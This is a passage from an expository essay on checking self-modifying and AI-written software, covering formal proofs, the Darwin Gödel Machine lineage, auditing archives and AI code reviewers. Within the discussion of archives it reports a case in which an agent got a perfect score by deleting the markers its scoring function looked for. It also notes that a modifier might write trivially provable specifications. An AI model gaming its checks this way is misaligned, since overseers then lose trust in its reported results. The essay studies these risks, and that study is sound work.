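Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. Limiting a reasoner's memory and time does not remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for such reasoners. Trusting a successor too much also causes problems. In the procrastination paradox, a machine must eventually press a button, but may wait whenever it can prove that a later version will press it. If every version can rely on the next in this way, each can wait and none ever presses the button.

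Reasoning with probabilities may offer a way around this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason this way. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It uses several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. These results concern idealised agents and are still far from a procedure for accepting code.

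The Löbian obstacle arises because each version has to prove that the next version's reasoning is sound. People who run an ordinary program can avoid this by keeping one checker outside the self-modifying code and running it on every version. No version then has to prove anything about the checker's logic, which people trust for the same reasons mathematicians do, and the three-hundredth proof can use the same axioms as the first. However, the system cannot replace its own checker, so people have to judge any change to it themselves. The obstacle is therefore a serious problem for a machine that must improve indefinitely without supervision, but much less serious for a software library.

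### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another theorem may seem to rule out proving every change correct. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a result about what programs do, rather than how their text looks. Write φₑ for the function that program e computes, and let C be any set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program e, whether φₑ belongs to C. It follows that no checker can correctly decide, for every version a modifier might write, whether that version's output will meet a given specification.

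The theorem is about all programs at once. One can still prove something about a particular program, or build a checker that answers either "proved" or "not proved". In proof-carrying code, which works this way, the code's author must find the proof, and code without a valid one does not run, however good it is. Such a checker will reject some correct versions, but the modifier can often avoid this by writing code that is easier to reason about, for example by adding a test before a risky operation, as Necula suggested.

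Rice's theorem does not apply to questions with limits on size. A program with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could determine what it does by trying every case. That is rarely practical. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes, for example, has more than 150 million digits. People therefore still need a proof, but the theorem gives no reason to think they cannot find one. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about his machine, which has to deal with only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

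### From seL4 to 123 libraries

For years, seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, was the standard example of verified software. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The team proved that 7,500 of the lines of C meet their specification, and left out 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code. The proof took about 20 person-years. The team wrote its 200,000 lines by hand and checked them with a program called Isabelle. Early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed 144 more, mostly slips such as typos and misreadings of the specification.

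There is some evidence that such proofs hold up in use. The seL4 project cites a study that tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a proof of correctness. The testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and could not find any wrongly translated code in the version under development in early 2011, though they had found some in every other compiler they tested.

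Proofs have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. It turned these tests into theorems that cover every input up to a fixed size, rather than only the inputs tried.

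The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The core of the Rocq theorem prover checked them. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines for each instruction, while seL4 needed about 27 for each line of C. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but it suggests that proofs have become easier to produce, though no shorter.

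The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, so a library may still have faults that an attacker can reach by another route. It also assumes a single-threaded program with all its library code built in, a fixed amount of memory, a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Claude patched some of the libraries, so for those, the proof covers the patched code.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem's own caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard C library. Leip's team is working on x86, where the task is harder. One routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions there, against 14 in the RISC-V version. The team has published a proof that covers full runs of one program, but it assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses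 a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins. Both projects do at least reason about compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

### Keeping proofs valid as the code changes

A lineage needs a valid proof in every generation, and with human provers this took a lot of work. The seL4 team added a small feature that took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Another change, to the way programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the proof relied on elsewhere. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. A modifier could easily produce a change like that on any night.

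If a model can write proofs easily enough, nobody has to repair the old proof, because the model can write a new one for the new code. The project with the 123 libraries makes this plausible, but it does not measure how much work it takes to re-prove one program three hundred times as its structure deteriorates. The library would need that measurement.

Someone also has to keep the specifications up to date. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that if a person must write a specification for each codebase, human work grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The company proposes writing one specification generator for a whole class of tasks, such as translating programs from one language to another, so that the human work stays the same however many tasks there are.

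In a lineage, the natural class is changes that are meant to preserve behaviour, such as tidying code or speeding it up. The generated specification would require the new version to give the same output as its parent for every input. If three hundred changes in a row meet it, the last version behaves exactly as the original did, even if their code has little in common. A modifier could then do the restructuring that Parnas recommended with little risk. But all three changes to the library's program were meant to alter what borrowers received or when, and for such changes somebody has to specify the new behaviour.

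A modifier could write that specification too, but the proof would then give much less assurance. The modifier could choose a statement such as "Every email has a recipient," which is easy to prove and would have been true of every version. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by taking their requirements from existing tests. It is sensible for people to write or approve the statements and leave the proofs to the model. People also have far less to read this way. Leip notes that the statements about a program are much shorter than the proofs, and the specification of seL4, in the same notation, is a third as long as the C code.

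### What the specification leaves out

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so a mistake in the specification ends up in the product. The proof may also cover less than people assume. The file-compression program lean-zip has proofs that its compression and decompression work, but nobody verified the code that reads an archive's header. A 156-byte file whose header falsely lists the size of its contents as several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

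Kleppmann expects that the hard part will become knowing whether people have proved the properties they cared about. Many of those properties are never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The library's fault with renewed books is a logic bug. The program sends the wrong notice without crashing or misusing memory, so it could still be proved memory-safe.

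A better specification could have caught it. Suppose the librarian had required a proof that the program never sends an overdue notice for a book that isn't overdue at that moment. The modifier could not have proved this even for its first change, because a saved list may include a book that was returned yesterday. The checker would have rejected that change, so the 26-hour wait and the subtracted day would not have followed.

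However, a program that sends no emails also meets this requirement. The librarian would have to add a second requirement, that everyone with an overdue book gets a notice that morning, and no program can guarantee this if the catalogue may be down all night. She would have to assume that the catalogue responds at least once before, say, six o'clock. Then a program that keeps querying the catalogue until it responds would meet both requirements. But nobody can prove the assumption by studying the reminder program, because it is about the catalogue.

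Writing these sentences down takes a few minutes, but thinking of them before the first complaint is much harder. If Lehman was right that an E-type program has no complete specification, the librarian will never think of them all.

Defenders of proof reply that an incomplete specification is still worth having, and the evidence supports them. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. People can state this requirement without knowing what the program is for, and it rules out a class of faults that attackers often exploit. OpenNET reports that Claude's attempts to prove memory safety uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. A proof can cover more when a public standard defines correct behaviour. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms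 to the format's specification.

A property of this kind can stay the same through hundreds of generations while the code changes completely. A proof that the reminder program cannot alter the catalogue would have ensured that no later version could damage the library's records, although it would not have prevented any of the wrong notices.

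## The view that tests, selection and a full record are enough

For most useful changes to a program, nobody can prove in advance that they will help. Even an extra tool may not help a coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works with others. People who build evolutionary systems prefer to try a change and measure the result. They also keep earlier versions so that anyone can inspect them, or go back to one if a newer version turns out badly.

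One of their experiments produced a gap in performance whose size would have been hard to predict by reading the two designs. The system tried twice to let its agent edit part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file. One agent kept the old command and gained options for editing by line or by fragment of text. The other replaced the old command with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another, provided the text occurs only once in the file. The first agent solved 23.3% of its test tasks, and the second solved 40.5%. The second had also inherited an improved way of viewing files, so the editing command may not explain the whole gap.

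### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a small coding agent that runs on a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment. The agent has one tool for running commands and another that can view or overwrite only whole files. The system runs for 80 iterations and produces one new agent in each. It changes the agent's code but not the model.

The scores come from two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, the agent has to fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages.

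Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. Let α be the share of tasks that an agent has solved, and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight, w, divided by the total weight of all the candidates. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so the system picks it about a tenth as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05.

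In the next step, diagnosis, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's logs in these experiments, although in principle the parent reads its own. o1 received the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent had failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It listed possible improvements, chose one and wrote it up as a request to a software engineer. It was told to propose a change that would help on any project. Because o1 saw the private tests, the system could have stored the answers instead, but Zhang, Hu and their co-authors inspected the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

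The parent then carries out the request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code it edits is its own.

The new agent takes its tests in stages because 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. It first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.

A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and as in Xu's system, it does not have to beat its parent. The system discards the rest. On SWE-bench only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, so the archive leaves out almost half of the agents the system tried. An auditor might want to see those failures, because they could explain why a later agent does something in a roundabout way.

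### Scores and controls

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. In one control, the original agent made every change, so improved agents never did the modifying. In another, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version. They also tried a variant that always chose the best-scoring agent as the parent. The table gives scores on the tasks used during the runs. The original agent scored 20.0% and 14.0% on these tasks.

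| Condition | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive the system hardly improved, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. The search therefore depends on the same archive that people want for inspection, so developers have their own reason to keep it. Letting the agents modify themselves also helped, though less. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so chance alone probably does not explain a ten-point gap there. The SWE-bench comparison is less certain because repeating those runs is expensive.

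In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier version. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both agents.

The SWE-bench gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The same evolved agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as well as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark.

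The Polyglot agent transferred less well. It solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. It had used o3-mini to solve the exercises during its evolution. When either Claude model replaced o3-mini, it beat the original by little more than one percentage point, or about three of the 225 exercises. Zhang and colleagues count this as further evidence of general improvement, but such a small difference is very weak evidence.

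### What it changed in its own code

The paper's appendix prints the patches, or sets of edits, that led to the best agents. The best SWE-bench agent is only six patches away from the original:

- It checks whether its answer is empty or changes only test files, and if so tries again, up to three attempts in all.
- It can view a chosen range of lines in a file.
- It edits by replacing an exact piece of text.
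- When its conversation with the model grows too long, it summarises the older part and carries on.
- It writes up to three candidate solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and selects the best.
- It shows each new attempt the earlier solutions and their test results.

The four patches in the Polyglot line add repeated attempts, new editing commands (including one that undoes an edit), a correction to one of those commands, and more detailed test reports.

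The code looks decent but hurried, and a competent Python programmer could follow all of it in an afternoon. The functions have sensible names, each patch does roughly one thing, and three of the six SWE-bench patches come with tests.

Careful reading still turns up problems, such as an interaction between two of the SWE-bench patches that each make sense alone. The patch that added retries set a limit of three attempts. The patch that added candidate solutions kept this limit and introduced a separate setting for the number of candidates, also three. If someone later raises that setting to five, nothing will change, because the older limit still stops the loop after three attempts.

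The patch that summarises long conversations keeps only the opening instructions and the two newest messages unchanged, and it summarises or drops everything else. According to the patch's description, however, the function keeps tool results as they are, "for accuracy". An auditor who trusted the description would be wrong about what the agent can still see.

On Polyglot, the correction was to a command that inserts text at a given line. Text inserted at line 1 used to go to the top of the file. Now it goes below line 1, so the command can no longer add text at the top of a file that isn't empty. A comment describes this as "the correct position" but includes no explanation of what was wrong with the old one. One guess is that the model changed the command to match how it works in some other editors.

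The agents got the best scores in their runs despite these problems, so the tests created little incentive to fix them.

### What the successors add

Later systems make more use of the archive. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses a parent by adding up the successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants, and it favours agents whose combined record is good. An agent with a modest score can therefore be chosen as a parent many times if its descendants do well.

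The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this rule but changes the modifier's input. The Darwin and Huxley versions base each change on one failed task. The Mendel version can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or attempts at the same task by agents from different branches. If one of those agents succeeded, the modifier tries to identify why and adapts that approach to the other agent's code.

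Liu and colleagues compared the Huxley and Mendel versions using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the same starting agents and 200 task evaluations each. On 60 Polyglot exercises, scores rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the Huxley version and to 93.2% with the Mendel version. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, they rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with Huxley and to 78.3% with Mendel. The five-point difference on SWE-bench is three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for few independent runs. Models have also improved so much that an agent that had not yet evolved, scoring 68.3%, did better than the best agent from the 2025 experiment, though on a smaller set of tasks.

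Borrowing ideas across branches makes the lineage harder to follow. The archive attaches the new agent to only one of the two branches, so tracing its ancestry will not reveal the agent that supplied the idea unless the record of the change names that agent separately.

*Hyperagents*, also led by Jenny Zhang, removes a different restriction. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed diagnosis step written for coding, and it depends on better coders also being better at modifying themselves. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the whole modifier editable. The modifier's first instruction was to modify any part of the code, and it could rewrite its own prompts, tools, memory and order of work. In the main experiments, the evaluator, the rule for choosing parents, the tasks, the language model and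 the number of iterations stayed fixed.

They ran each method five times and reported the median. In coding, the new system did about as well as the old one, and its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. They also had it predict which research papers conferences had accepted, and design reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements during training. Accuracy on the papers rose from zero to 71.0%, compared with 63.0% for a reviewer program designed by people. That rise exaggerates the gain, because the original agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

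When people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step for these tasks, it reached 59.0% on the papers and 0.348 on the robot. Neither result differs significantly from the new system's. The clearest advantage of an editable modifier here is that people don't have to rewrite that step themselves.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the modifier itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues took modifiers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them improve a program for grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. After 50 iterations, the graders reached a median accuracy of 62.0%, while those produced with the original modifier stayed at zero. But the advantage shrank when the whole system could keep evolving for 200 iterations. It reached 64.0% when it started from the evolved agents and 61.0% when it started from scratch, a difference that was not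 significant. So the evolved modifier helped the system improve faster at first, but may not have raised its final accuracy.

In a further experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. It then scored an average of 0.491 on the paper and robot tasks, compared with 0.428 when parents were chosen at random and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of these differences was significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results, from fixed tasks and unchanging models, do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

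### The archive as a tool of audit

The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", which would make the system harder for people to understand and control. One of the system's safeguards is its archive, which lets reviewers trace the lineage of changes.

Sakana AI's article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system the company developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, and reports a case in which the record of changes helped. In a side experiment, an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring function checked for. The company says the agent's lineage allowed it to catch this quickly, but that lineage was only two changes long, and the researchers had put the markers there themselves.

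An archive is useful for some parts of an audit. It makes restoring an old version easy, although doing so also discards every good change made since. If a fault persists in every later version, an auditor can quickly find the change that introduced it by testing the version in the middle of the line, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. In a line of 300 generations, this takes at most nine tests.

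Someone has to notice a fault before they can trace it, and finding the change that introduced it does not fully explain it. Suppose a borrower complains about the library's overdue notice for a renewed book. The librarian could test each stored version with a book renewed on its last day, and would find that the fault began with the third change, which treats every book as due a day early. But this change causes the wrong email only in combination with a rule from the previous generation, which doesn't cancel a reminder until the loan has ended. If she restores the version before the third change, the emails arrive a day late again. To repair the fault properly, she has to understand how the two changes work together.

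More changes create more combinations. Fifty changes make 1,225 pairs, and most of these pairs do not interact, but a list of changes does not show which ones do. A reader can find the conflict between the two limits in the SWE-bench agent because there are only six patches to compare.

A change's survival also does not mean that it was useful. The evaluator scores whole versions, so a harmful change can survive if a helpful one makes up for it. The two dips show that the winning line even kept versions that lowered the score when they were introduced. Someone has to remove a change and rerun the tests to find out whether it still helps, and may have to adjust later changes that depend on it. Liu and colleagues also caution that good evidence does not guarantee a correct or maintainable edit, and that a faulty edit can persist in descendants.

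A good archive can store reasons as well as edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 wrote a proposal for every change, describing the problem and the intended improvement. This is close to the record that Parnas asked for. In *Hyperagents*, the system began to keep such notes without being told to. After one version accepted 94% of the papers it reviewed, the system attributed its leniency to phrases such as "critical yet fair" in its prompt, and proposed stricter criteria. The newcomer to the library's program would have needed this kind of information.

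But these notes can be wrong. Two of the notes printed in *Hyperagents* disagree about an earlier version. One gives 53% as its acceptance rate for papers, and the other gives 53% as its rejection rate. The other figures in the notes show that the first is right. People make such mistakes too. The proposals for the two editing commands appear to be swapped in the appendix to the 2025 paper. As labelled, the agent that gained line editing had been asked for text replacement, and vice versa, so a reader who trusted the labels would conclude that both agents had ignored their instructions.

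So far, the evidence that people can audit these lineages comes mainly from the teams that built the systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers report that they found no harmful or malicious behaviour and that the changes focused mainly on improving coding. This is reassuring about the changes they read, but it does not show how well outsiders could audit a lineage. Researchers could measure this by planting faults in a long lineage, giving some auditors only the final code and others the whole archive, and comparing what each group finds and how long it takes.

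In the 2025 experiment, the winning SWE-bench line gained only six changes in about two weeks, so a person could easily have read each one on the day it appeared. *Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems may come to change far faster than people can audit them. At that pace, a complete record would still be easy to keep, but people would struggle to read it all.

One response is to make the code easier to audit. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors suggest that a system could modify itself to be more transparent if its evaluator rewarded transparency. That requires a way to measure transparency, and Nedelcu's objection that nobody can immediately measure maintainability applies here too. A rough substitute might be to give each new version to a fresh model session, ask for the same small change, and count the tokens it needs. If the count kept rising over generations, the evaluator could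 stop accepting new features until the modifier had simplified the code.

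## The view that software can diagnose and check itself

Some people would let software find its own faults, repair them and check the repairs, because it can read its own code and records at any hour and far faster than a person can. They argue that systems already change faster than people can follow, and that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. If they are right, an automatic checker could keep up with a lineage that changes too fast for any human auditor, and people could rely on its checks without trusting the code it examines.

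Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this.

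### Autonomic computing

The idea is older than language models. In October 2001, IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for even skilled people to install, tune and maintain. It proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that controls the heart rate without conscious thought. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described systems that would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves, while administrators set only the goals.

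In their design, each part of the system, such as a database or a printer, has a manager program that runs a loop of four steps:

- Monitor: collect measurements from the part and its surroundings.
- Analyse: work out what the measurements mean, including what has gone wrong.
- Plan: choose what to do about it.
- Execute: carry out the plan.

All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, much as a modifier uses its archive.

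Kephart and Chess describe a fault in an imagined accounting system. An upgrade adds five modules. Minutes later, the system's tests find wrong output in three of them, and an amount that used to come out as $1,102.98 is now $102.98. The system immediately reverts to the old version. It can choose this remedy before diagnosing the cause because it only has to restore a version that worked.

Next, a component called the problem determiner uses the logs and information about which modules depend on which others to infer which of the three is at fault. It needs both because a module can produce wrong output just because another one passed it bad data. For a lasting fix, the system sends a report to a software developer, who corrects the module. Kephart and Chess would also let a system install an existing patch that matches its diagnosis, or alert a programmer if there is no such patch.

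A modifier built on a language model can go further by writing a new remedy itself. In the library's program, the modifier's first diagnosis was right, but the remedy it chose caused the trouble.

Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Systems would at first only gather information, then suggest actions, and act on their own only as people came to trust them. They also warned that self-management would "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake people made in setting goals, and that such mistakes would be very hard to trace. Since no test system could be as large and complex as the real one, they suggested testing a new component by running it alongside a trusted one that does similar work.

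### Software that changes its design while it runs

Richard Gabriel and Ron Goldman, at Sun Microsystems, wanted software to be responsible for keeping itself working. In *Conscientious Software*, they imagined programs that would carry their complete source code and tests, test themselves continually and recover from errors as they occurred. Gabriel and Goldman thought testing before release could never be enough, because specifications are "always incomplete" and even tests that run every line can miss a fault that appears only when the program takes a particular combination of paths. The library's wrong notices are a fault of this kind.

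They proposed separating the code that does the work from the code that keeps the system running. In the library, one program would send the reminders, and a second would watch, test and repair the first. The second program could then stay small and change rarely, which would make it easier to audit.

Researchers have since built software that chooses its own design while running. They start with a pool of small building blocks, several of which do the same job in different ways and should pass the same tests. In one experiment, a web server could be assembled in 42 ways, for example with or without compressing its replies. A learning algorithm tried different designs, measured how quickly each handled requests and settled on the best one for the current traffic. On different hardware it chose different designs for the same traffic.

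This works well partly because people have narrowed the choice to assemblies that are meant to do the same thing. A poor choice should therefore slow the server down without making its results wrong, and a single number, available almost at once, is enough to rank the assemblies. But even if each assembly passes its own tests, switching between them may be unsafe, because a switch in the middle of a task can leave the server in a state that neither assembly would reach by itself. The researchers designed a new programming language largely to prevent this.

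### Checking one answer at a time

For some problems, software can check an answer with a mathematical guarantee. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) developed the theory of program checking, an idea of Manuel Blum's. Each time a program runs, a program checker examines its answer for that input, assuming nothing about how the program works. Children do this when they check a subtraction by adding. By contrast, a proof of correctness covers every input, and testing covers a sample of inputs before release.

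Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. Let π(x) be the correct answer for input x, and P(x) the program's answer. The user picks a number k, which sets how reliable the check must be. For any program P that always finishes, and any input I, a checker must do two things:

- If P(x) = π(x) for every x, output "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
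- If P(I) ≠ π(I), output "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If the program is right about I but wrong about some other input, the checker may output either word.

Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Without this requirement, a checker could meet the definition by running a second program known to be correct and comparing the answers, but anyone who had such a program would not need the first one. The requirement also forces the checker to work differently from the program, which makes it less likely to repeat the program's mistakes. Running the same program twice might reveal a hardware fault, but not an error in the code.

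A checker can even find errors by comparing a program's answers with one another. Kompella and Adleman's checker is for programs that calculate the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, a common step in encryption. It uses the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose a program reports that 3⁵ divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 4, when the right answer is 5. The checker picks a random number, say 2, and has the program calculate the remainders for 3² and 3⁷. The program correctly returns 2 and 3. But 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, not 3, so the checker can report that at least one of the answers is wrong without calculating 3⁵ itself.

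This works only if the program is correct for most exponents, so the full checker tests that first. The checker also treats the program as a fixed function, whose output for one input does not depend on the other inputs tested. Within those limits, the method strongly supports the idea that software can help to check itself, because the checker can use an untrusted program's own outputs as evidence that the program is wrong.

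### Freivalds' check

The best-known example concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method of multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but UC Davis' *Lecture 10* points out that the code for them may be complex and therefore buggy. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to check the result.

Suppose a program claims that A × B = C. The checker makes a column r of n random digits, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It accepts C if:

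A(Br) = Cr

The checker multiplies B by r and then multiplies A by the result, so it never computes A × B. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n² multiplications, and the checker does this three times.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). If the program returns 9 in place of the 8, the four possible choices of r give these results:

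| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Error caught |

The check misses this error half the time, and it never does worse than that for any wrong product. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, gives the proof. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero, say dᵢⱼ, in row i and column j. The check misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row, so for row i:

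dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0

Once the checker has picked all the other digits, at most one value of rⱼ can make this sum zero. Since rⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/2. A correct product always passes.

If each round uses a new random column, the chance that all k rounds miss a wrong product is at most 1/2ᵏ. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, and the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications.

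### What such a check needs

Freivalds' check works because it tests a precise claim, that C is the product of A and B. The test doesn't require knowing what the matrices are for.

The checker also has to be simpler than the program, and whether it can be depends on the task. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying the calculations inside language models, notes that using Freivalds' method to check the product of a matrix and a single column takes about as much work as redoing the multiplication.

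Finally, the program must not be able to predict the random digits, so the checker should pick r only after the program has delivered C. If the checker always used (1, 0) in the example above, the program could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) makes a similar point about an older method based on fixed sums of rows and columns, which misses infinitely many patterns of error. Some checks, such as adding to check a subtraction, need no randomness because they always show whether the answer is right.

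Freivalds' check has at least an even chance of catching a single wrong entry among a million, but ordinary testing with random inputs gives no such guarantee. If one in 5,000 of the library's loans is renewed on its last day, a test on a randomly chosen loan has a one in 5,000 chance of revealing the wrong notice. A run of 1,000 such tests would miss it about 82% of the time.

### Reviewers built on language models

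AI companies now use language models to review code on a large scale. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reviewing code can take less computation than writing it, because writing a correct change may require a broad search, while a few well-chosen guesses and tests are often enough to show that a change is wrong. In the paper's experiment, a reviewer that used a small fraction of the writer's tokens still found a large share of the serious faults people had already confirmed. When the reviewer was given fewer tokens, however, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

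Unlike Freivalds' check, this kind of review has no known limit on how often it misses a fault. OpenAI even chose to let its reviewer miss more, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the chances that a comment is right or wrong. The other terms are the loss that a correct comment prevents, the effort a person spends checking it, and the damage a false alarm does.

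Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. On average, a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. A comment with a 10% chance loses 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9 = −8), so the reviewer should not make it, although one in ten such comments would point to a real fault. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer who reports no problems may still have suspicions. In a self-modifying system, where another program can follow up each comment, false alarms may waste much less time, and it would then make sense to report more suspicions.

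Developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The reviewer and the writer also use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same errors.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it is merged. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a good result for an additional check but would be a poor one for the only check. The figure doesn't show how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

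Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool in which several agents look for bugs at the same time, try to confirm what they find and rank the results by severity. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The real rate of false alarms could be higher, since a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, which does not approve changes itself.

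### How much the reviewers miss

Independent measurements from 2026 vary widely. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found in March that several AI reviewers, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, identified only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

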